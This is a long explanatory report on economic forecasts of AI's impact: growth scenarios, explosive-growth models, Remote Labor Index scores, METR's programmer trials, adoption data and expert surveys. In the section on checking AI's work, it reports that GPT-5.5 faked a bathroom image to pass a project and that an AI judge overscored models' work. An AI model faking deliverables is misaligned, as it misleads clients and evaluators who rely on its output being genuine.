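Two more assumptions affect jobs and wages. AI does half of its work without a person in the modest scenario and 90 percent in the extreme one. For every two tasks that AI automates, the modest scenario adds one new task for people, which is roughly what happened between 1987 and 2017, while the extreme scenario adds none.

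All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures for tasks affected and work done with AI, and follow S-shaped curves to 2030. AI does 1.4 percent of the economy's work at the start. By mid-2027, that share would rise to about 1.9 percent in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. Someone who could measure the share well would therefore have some idea within a year of which path the economy was on.

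### Where the extra output comes from

GDP rises by much more than TFP in these scenarios because firms need computers and buildings for the work that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. GDP rises by 28 log points. TFP adds roughly 13 and the extra capital roughly 20, while higher unemployment subtracts about 5.

The result therefore depends on how much more capital investors supply when the return on it rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in what firms pay to use capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. They chose this number without a direct measurement and use it in every scenario. The table gives their results for other values.

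| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | 8.3% | 32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% | +30.1% |

In the extreme scenario, this input can double the GDP gain, and it determines whether the average worker earns more or less than they would without AI. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and keep most of the gain. Korinek and colleagues consider 3 percent fairly high for five years, but argue that companies can build data centres in a year or two with money from all over the world. A shortage of electricity or chips would make a lower value more realistic.

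### When AI also does the research

In Anthropic's model, AI's help with research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by then. Research gets a fixed share of GDP, so its funding rises by about a third as GDP grows, but ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The extra research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but this would take decades. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of this effect is probably too low, because new ideas in the model don't help AI take over more tasks.

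Models of explosive growth include that feedback. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish explosions in which the growth rate keeps rising forever from those in which output becomes infinite by a certain date. Infinite output is impossible, so a model that reaches it must have left out some limit, and the date is best read as a sign of when growth would become extremely fast.

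In their survey of such models, Trammell and Korinek write that AI could let capital "self-replicate" by doing the work of production, and "self-improve" by doing research. To see what replication alone can do, suppose that machines do all the work, including making more machines. Growth is then

share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

In Anthropic's model, the economy has $3.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, so each dollar of capital goes with about 29 cents of output. If 20 percent of output is invested and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy would grow only 0.7 percent a year at that ratio. It would grow 15 percent a year if a dollar of machines produced a dollar of yearly output. Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth unless the machines also produce a lot for what they cost.

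Research could make them cheaper. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when AI research would keep speeding itself up without more chips or more human researchers. AI can become more capable, which means that it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, which means that it gets more research done with the same chips. Both have to improve fast enough:

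- efficiency: λη / β must be above 1
- capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) must be above 1

If AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ how little parallel projects duplicate each other, and σ how easily one research task can replace another. If only efficiency rises, the tasks left to people limit research progress. If AI can do more tasks but efficiency stays the same, the same chips are spread across more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

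Tadepalli estimates the first expression at 1.07 and the second at 3.45. Both ranges are wide and include values below 1. AI research kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

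The 49 percent figure concerns progress in AI software, not the probability of explosive economic growth. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which could be another bottleneck. Even very fast progress in AI would lead to explosive growth only if it changed what the rest of the economy produces.

### How tightly bottlenecks bind

Models of explosive growth also contain bottlenecks, but usually weaker ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) showed that the tasks hardest to improve can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything else. Such tasks can also prevent an explosion when AI automates research.

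In Jones's weak-link formula, automating half the economy raises output by 19 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.2 and doubles it if the elasticity is 0.5, the value in Anthropic's model. Output would nearly triple at 0.61, which corresponds to the default setting that Potlogea and Ho report for Epoch's GATE. Those gains come before anyone builds extra capital.

Economists haven't measured this number well. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1, depending partly on whether researchers compare broad groups of occupations or narrower ones. At 1 or above, there is no bottleneck in this sense, because an unlimited supply of some tasks would allow unlimited output. Potlogea and Ho find that even with GATE's fairly high value, growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

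The research organisation RAND used many simulations to compare AI that only assists people with AI that can fully replace them. Replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly GDP growth, but the median was 2.6, so a minority of simulations with very fast growth pulled the average up. RAND calls the result an upper bound because it assumes the autonomous systems are safe and firms deploy them successfully.

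### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth. But they argue that it would require five conditions to all hold at once in the next 10 to 15 years, which they consider extremely unlikely. People who expect explosive growth had answered several of their points in earlier work.

AI would have to automate work quickly and across the whole economy. Acemoglu doubts it will, because many jobs, such as nursing and teaching, depend on context and have no clear measure of success. According to AI Frontiers, Korinek instead thinks that tasks fall along a continuous range of difficulty and that AI can keep advancing to harder ones. AI may also speed up its own adoption by handling regulatory paperwork.

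A single year of double-digit growth may not require automating the whole economy. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent while AI does 30 percent of all work, without rapid progress in robotics. That figure is logarithmic and equals 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, so MacAskill would narrowly win his bet with Moll if such a year occurred. But the growth comes from AI spreading to more tasks, and much of it would end once AI had spread.

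People would also have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes. When a product becomes cheap, people often spend more of their income on other things, such as care from another person or a house in a good location. If half of all spending goes to industries that grow by 30 percent a year and half to industries that grow by 1 percent, the economy grows by 15.5 percent. If the fast industries' share falls to 20 percent, growth drops to 6.8 percent, even though those industries are growing as fast as before.

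This is the weak-link argument again, and AI optimists mostly reply that AI will take over the slow industries as well. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. The objection is fair when applied to their prediction of how fast automation will happen, which relies heavily on past machines. It applies less to the weak links themselves, because people would still want scarce land and human company whatever kind of machine did the rest.

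Firms will invest only if they expect to sell enough of the output. In the extreme scenario, total wages are only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Nearly all the extra spending would therefore have to come from owners of capital, the firms they invest in, or people who receive some of the gains through taxes and benefits. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns that automation on this scale would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market that makes AI innovation profitable.

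Most growth models rule out a slump in which lost jobs reduce spending and lead to more job losses, because they count investment as demand and assume that whatever people save is invested. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce such a slump. If one happened, their forecast would be wrong about the kind of outcome to expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish doubted that an economy could grow by 30 percent a year without making almost everyone richer.

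Another condition is that cyberattacks carried out with AI don't destroy too much value. A single attack that wiped out 5 percent of output would reduce that year's growth from 10 percent to 4.5 percent, but wouldn't necessarily slow growth afterwards. To keep growth in single digits for a decade, attacks would have to recur or make firms reluctant to rely on AI. RAND's assumption of safe systems excludes much of this risk, and Anthropic's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

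Finally, Moll and Imas say that AI would have to automate research and thereby make technology itself improve explosively. Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up both production and research. In Tadepalli's simulations, a lasting acceleration of AI research is about as likely as not. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches double digits with almost no help from faster research in the rest of the economy. But that scenario assumes a much larger saving on each task by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues say already includes any gains from AI improving itself.

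If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be 17 percent. The conditions are related, though. AI that could do research would probably also automate more jobs, so those two conditions are more likely to hold together. But faster automation could make weak demand more likely, so it isn't clear whether 17 percent would be too low or too high.

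Supporters of explosive growth also appeal to history. In the Asterisk debate, Tamay Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up. That shows an economy can build and reorganise that fast, but those countries could copy technology from elsewhere.

The Industrial Revolution is the other precedent. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) puts British growth per person at 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and 1.02 percent from 1850, a 15-fold increase. But single years with ten times the average growth were already fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began. An acceleration equally large relative to the usual variation between years would raise growth in rich countries today to only about 2.8 percent. This is a good reason not to treat another tenfold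 rise as historically normal, but Clancy's method can't show how fast an economy could grow if machines did most of the work.

### How an input goes out of date

Exposure contributes more than any other input to the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, and it dates quickly. In March 2023 Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published a study in which human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a work task takes without lowering the quality. The raters judged that a language model alone could do this for about 15 percent of tasks, and one with extra software built around it for 47 to 56 percent.

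Acemoglu took his exposed share from these ratings, and the OECD economists used them too. The range for 2030 in Anthropic's model also comes from the ratings, and its extreme value of 50 percent is near their upper end. So even in the extreme scenario, AI in 2030 affects about as many tasks as the raters in 2023 thought language models could affect with the right software. If AI affected all office and professional work, which is 62 percent of the total, the formula's TFP gain would be a quarter larger than in that scenario.

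AI has changed a great deal since those ratings. Tadepalli cites measurements by METR, which tests AI systems, of how long the software and research tasks that models complete half the time would take a human. That length has doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, it grew 64-fold between March 2023 and September 2026. Some tasks that raters considered out of reach probably no longer are, though this doesn't mean that 64 times as many tasks are exposed.

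Acemoglu's 23 percent has a similar problem. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated what share of visual work would be worth automating at the costs of the time. Language models do different work, and their costs have changed.

The cost saving is easier to replace with a newer figure. In 2025 Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude that it saves about 80 percent of the time a task would take. With that number in place of 27 percent, Acemoglu's forecast becomes

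0.20 × 0.23 × 0.80 × 0.535 = 2.0 percent over ten years

That is three times his original figure but still well below Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent. It works out to about 0.2 points a year. With a saving this large, the result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The result is 2.0 percent if tasks can't replace one another at all, 2.8 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and 4.0 percent if it is 1.

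The 80 percent figure is probably too high for the economy as a whole. People choose to use Claude where it helps, Claude itself estimated the times, and the figure leaves out much of the work of checking its answers. Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that gain, measured in logarithms, because workplace trials find smaller effects.

Even their more cautious inputs suggest that Acemoglu's forecast may be too low. For mid-2026, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.25 percent, and 0.38 percent with their highest starting value for the cost saving. These gains are already about 40 to 60 percent of what Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. The estimate depends heavily on the judgement that people use AI for 10 percent of the work it affects. If the true figure were 5 percent, the gain would be half as large.

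A gain of that size is compatible with the national data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. In Anthropic's modest scenario, the gain passes Acemoglu's ten-year total by 2030 but adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Productivity figures vary too much from year to year to confirm an effect that small, so forecasters have to measure the model's inputs directly to check them.

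## What experiments and usage data show about capability and adoption

One way to measure what AI can do is to give it paid work that people have already done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 finished projects, mostly from professionals on the freelancing website Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the average price to $633.

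An AI agent, a system that can use software and work through many steps by itself, gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare the results. The agent passes if at least two of them decide that its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent passed six of the 240 projects. Many failures were crude, such as videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 18 percent of the agents' deliveries contained corrupted files, and 36 percent were incomplete. The table adds later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

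| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A researcher who put the October 2025 score into a growth model and published the results a year later would have used a figure about one-sixteenth of the current one.

Extending the trend is difficult too. The score doubled roughly every three months, and two more doublings would take it past 100 percent. A straight line through the first and last scores gives 80 percent by late 2027. Forecasters often extend the odds (passes divided by failures) instead, because odds can keep growing without the score exceeding 100 percent. The odds rose 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70, and another 27-fold rise would bring the score to 95 percent. One year of data can't show which method is better,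 and the remaining projects may be hard for different reasons than the ones AI can already do.

Part of the improvement came from a better setup around the models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its work before delivery. Whether the gain came from the model or the setup hardly matters for an economic forecast, since firms can buy both, but it matters more for measuring how fast the models themselves are improving.

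The tests also show how AI can be capable of a job before it is worth paying for. The centre let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much and a client couldn't tell in advance which ones would succeed, an acceptable result would cost an average of about $950 at a success rate of 15.8 percent. At 41.3 percent, it would cost $363. That is below the average freelancer's price but above the median, and the client would have to check every delivery.

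### Work outside the index

The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded physical work and work that takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent could pass all 240 projects and still be poor at the excluded work.

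The projects also stay the same while clients' requests change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. A rising score on old projects therefore doesn't mean that freelancers lose work at the same rate.

The Remote Labor Index understates AI's usefulness because it grades each project as a pass or a fail. A nearly finished floor plan counts as a failure, even if a freelancer who started from it could save a day. Tests that give partial credit produce much higher scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average, compared with 17.9 and 20.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Newer models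 also fell short on Epoch's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Forecasters need to know how a score is calculated, because partial credit is closer to measuring how much AI could help a worker, while a pass rate is closer to measuring how often it could replace one.

### A trial with experienced programmers

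METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to see how much AI helps skilled people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had each worked on a large open-source project for about five years on average. (Anyone can read and propose changes to open-source software.) The trial had four steps:

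1. The programmers listed real tasks from their projects, such as errors to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.
2. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.
3. They did the work, usually recording their screens, and reported how long it took. With AI, most used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.
4. Becker and colleagues compared the times for the 136 tasks with AI and the 110 without, adjusting for how difficult the programmers had expected each task to be.

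Earlier studies often counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which can rise because AI writes longer code. This trial set the tasks before random assignment, so longer code couldn't inflate the measured output.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
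| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The economists expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 61 minutes with it, but the actual figure was 119. They were forecasting the right quantity, but their error was so large that they predicted a speedup when AI actually slowed the work. The programmers' error was specific to AI, since they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between expected and actual times.

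Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the programmers knew their projects very well, while the AI struggled with more than a million lines of code and with unwritten rules. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The trial had only 16 participants, too few to show reliably how much each factor mattered. Even the main result is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent more time.

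### METR's later results

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI reduced working time by 18 percent for the returning programmers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR (2026) considers its estimates of how much time AI saves programmers unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Leaving out tasks can make the measured savings much too low. For example, suppose AI saves 5 percent of the time on 70 tasks and 60 percent on another 30, all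 equally long. The true average is 21.5 percent, but if programmers submit only the first 70, the trial will measure 5 percent.

Programmers also began to run several AI agents at once and do other things while they waited, so it became unclear how much time a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up these programmers by early 2026, but it can't say by how much.

One solution is to compare newer AI with older AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot involved only one AI research task, and it doesn't show how fast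 people would have been without AI.

AI can increase people's speed more than the value of what they produce. If it lets a programmer make ten minor improvements that nobody would have bothered with before, the programmer's speed rises much more than their value to the firm. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people about speed and value separately.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. After an 11-week examination, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If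 the estimate is roughly right, measurements of capability will go out of date even faster than they did in 2025.

The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds up programmers now, but it remains good evidence about how people judge AI. Economists and AI experts overestimated its immediate benefit in a realistic setting, and people who had used it for weeks still believed it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. That is a reason to be careful with surveys in which workers report their own time savings, and with AI models' estimates of how long a task would have taken a person. The trial also shows that a tool can do well on standard tests and still slow down an expert, which could happen in other professions as they adopt AI.

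### How many firms use AI, and for how much work

The US Census Bureau surveys American firms every two weeks. The share that reported using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 18 percent in late 2025, partly because the bureau changed its question. It originally asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and in late 2025 it began asking about AI used in any part of the business.

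The share of firms that use AI is much larger than the share of work done with it. A law firm with 50 employees counts as a user if one of them drafts emails with ChatGPT. If, for example, the firms that use AI employ 30 percent of all workers, 40 percent of those workers use it, and they use it for 10 percent of their working time, then 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.10, or 1.2 percent, of all work is done with AI. The share of firms could double with little change in the amount of work done with AI, because the latest firms to adopt it may use it very little. That amount could also grow tenfold while the share of firms stayed the same.

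Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly find that, in mid-2026, adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Usage is also concentrated in a few kinds of work. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified conversations with Claude from November 2025. They found more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24 percent of conversations. About a third of conversations involved computing or mathematics. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, the ten most common tasks made up 32 percent of use.

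Usage trends can reverse quickly. Between January and August 2025, the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a whole task with little discussion rose from 27 to 39 percent. By November it fell to 32 percent, possibly because Anthropic had added features that made it easier to work on files with Claude. Anyone who extended the trend in August would have overestimated the November share.

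### Why firms may not use what AI can do

Price is the clearest obstacle to using robots for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. But they cost less than a worker for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. A forecaster who used the three-quarters figure to measure adoption would greatly overestimate it. The 40-year figure could also age badly, because better AI might make robots cheaper or more useful than past trends suggest.

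For office work, the time spent checking AI's output may matter more than the price of AI. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls this a "verification tax". Suppose a legal summary takes an hour to write, and AI produces a draft in five minutes. If a lawyer can check the draft in 20 minutes, the firm saves 35 minutes. If the lawyer has to spend an hour rereading all the cases, the firm loses five minutes. The lawyer can't skip the check, because the firm is liable for mistakes. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which the other side's lawyers had discovered.

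Frey contrasts a study of customer support, where AI raised productivity by 14 percent, with METR's 2025 trial, where AI slowed down experienced programmers. Changes to a complex program are less standard and harder to check than support answers. The contrast is useful, but by the time Frey wrote in May 2026, METR had reported that newer tools were probably making such programmers faster. Better AI reduces the work of checking if it makes fewer mistakes or can find them itself.

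AI can't yet reliably check complicated work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its average score for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 percent, although people had accepted only 8.3 percent of that model's work. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. Checking may become less of an obstacle in fields such as programming and mathematics, where software can test an answer, than in design or law.

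Regulation can require a person even where AI does the work well, for instance if only a licensed engineer may approve a building plan. Frey cites a federal judge in Texas who makes lawyers certify that they have checked anything AI drafted. Such rules can slow adoption, but clear rules about responsibility can also speed it up, because firms and insurers then know what they are liable for.

Adoption also depends on customers' preferences. Many people may accept AI for a tax return but want a human teacher for their child. These preferences could change with experience, and capability tests can't measure how quickly.

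### From steam engines to electric motors

The slowest part of adoption is often reorganising work. The economic historian Paul David made this point about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then surged.

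In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and build cheaper single-storey factories. But an owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to replace both at once.

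In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that a technology arrived in a country 45 years after its invention on average, with newer technologies arriving sooner. AI spread almost immediately by this measure, since people in most of the world could use ChatGPT within months of its release if they had a phone and an internet connection. But the measure doesn't include how much people use a technology. Appel and colleagues find that people in rich countries use Claude much more than people in poorer ones, and that the gap didn't narrow between August and November 2025.

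Within the United States, Claude use became more even across states. Its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has an equal amount, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. Appel and colleagues estimate that use per person could even out across states in two to five years, compared with about half a century for important 20th-century technologies. They admit that three months of data can't rule out a much slower pace. Use could also be equal across states but light in all of them.

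There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Firms already have the computers and internet connections they need for office work, and they can rent AI by the month instead of building a power plant. AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems and help train staff. New firms can organise around AI from the start and take customers from firms that don't adapt. But these advantages don't make courts, licensing boards or hospitals change their procedures quickly, so adoption could be very fast in software and slow in medicine.

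### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also affects the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained the effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time redesigning procedures, preparing data and learning. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output, so the firm seems to produce less with the same staff. Later the investment raises output and measured productivity climbs steeply, so its line on a chart is shaped like a J.

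A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. For three years, three of them work on introducing AI, and the firm sells 97 units a year. In the fourth year, all 100 return to their normal work, and the firm sells 106 units.

| Year | Units sold | Measured productivity growth | Growth if the new procedures count as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | | |
| 1 | 97 | −3% | 0% |
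| 2 | 97 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 97 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 106 | +9.3% | +6% |

The statistics understate growth in the first year and overstate it in the fourth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed, after counting the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

The J-curve, in which productivity falls while firms invest in adopting a technology and rises later, makes weak productivity figures harder to interpret. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it moves three of them to an AI project. Its output falls to 97 units whether the project is a good investment or a waste of time. Someone who uses the J-curve to explain every disappointing year would never discover that AI had failed. The explanation is more convincing if there is separate evidence of the investment,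 such as staff hours spent on new procedures, and if the firms that invested first later do better than the rest.

### Early effects on jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. The paper uses records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The declines were larger in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks than in those where they use it to assist their own work.

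The comparison controls for anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a fall in its sales, but it is less able to rule out other causes that affect young programmers in particular. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, accounting and programming, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said AI saved them about 3 percent of their working time. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, their pay and hours had changed no differently from those of other workers, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger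 than 1 percent.

Both results could be correct. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8 percent of an occupation, a 13 percent fall in their employment reduces the occupation's total employment by only about 1 percent. The Danish results on pay cover only people who already had jobs, so they would miss graduates whom firms never hired. Neither study covers the models of 2026, which can do far more without help.

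Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, see some effect of AI on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole. They expect most of the change to come later. Frey cites American labour productivity growth of only 0.2 percent over a year, adjusted for how hard firms were using their staff and machines. That fits the small productivity effect Carollo and colleagues found, though one year is too short to show a trend.

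### Why small effects fit very different futures

Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI did 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. If this share doubles every year, it will reach 5.6 percent in 2028 and 45 percent in 2031. But the doubling could stop in 2028 if the remaining work is too difficult, risky or expensive to hand over. In both scenarios, the formula for TFP gives a total gain of about 0.25 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028, using their lower estimate of the cost saving. By 2031, the gain is 8 percent if the doubling continues and still 1 percent if it stops.

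Small effects are therefore some evidence against a transformative future, but not much. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 20 percent chance. They think the probability of seeing only small effects by 2026 was 95 percent if AI's impact stays modest, and 80 percent if AI transforms the economy in the 2030s. After seeing small effects, they should lower their 20 percent to

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 17 percent

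The rise on the Remote Labor Index is similarly ambiguous, since AI could pass nearly every project while liability, prices and customers keep it out of most jobs. Small effects would be stronger evidence against a transformative future if they continued. If the forecaster thought small effects in 2032 had a 20 percent chance in a transformative future and a 95 percent chance in a modest one, seeing them then would lower the probability of a transformative future from the original 20 percent to 5 percent.

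## What economists, AI experts and forecasters expect, and how well they have predicted AI

The last calculation depends heavily on the forecaster's initial 20 percent, which has to be a judgement because it can't be obtained from usage data. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected judgements of this kind from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the others worked on AI policy.

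Everyone estimated how far AI would advance by 2030 and how fast the American economy would grow. They gave an overall growth forecast and a separate one for each of three levels of AI progress.

### Who answered

The survey took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts and offered them $100 an hour, but only 147 finished. Removing people who didn't meet the criteria left 121, or 2.5 percent of those contacted. A much larger share of superforecasters took part, 38 of 54.

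Only 26 percent of the economists who answered had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57 percent of everyone invited, and 35 percent lived in North America, compared with 55 percent of everyone invited. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners.

Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to economists whose experience level or continent was underrepresented. If experience were the only difference, each economist with more than 20 years of experience would count about 2.2 times (57 / 26). In practice, the largest weight was 13 times the smallest, and one economist accounted for 6 percent of the result.

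Weighting the responses by experience and continent left the economists' overall growth forecast at 2.5 percent, but lowered their forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. The economists who didn't take part may therefore be somewhat more cautious. But these weights can't correct for differences in interest in AI, and economists who spend a working day on a survey about AI may have unusual views about it.

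### Three levels of progress

The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult research problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
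- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and run a laboratory with human assistants. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, manages companies as well as a very good chief executive and shortens years of research to months or days. Robots do housework and factory work faster than most people.

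The table gives each group's average probabilities and median growth forecasts. "To 2030" means average yearly growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
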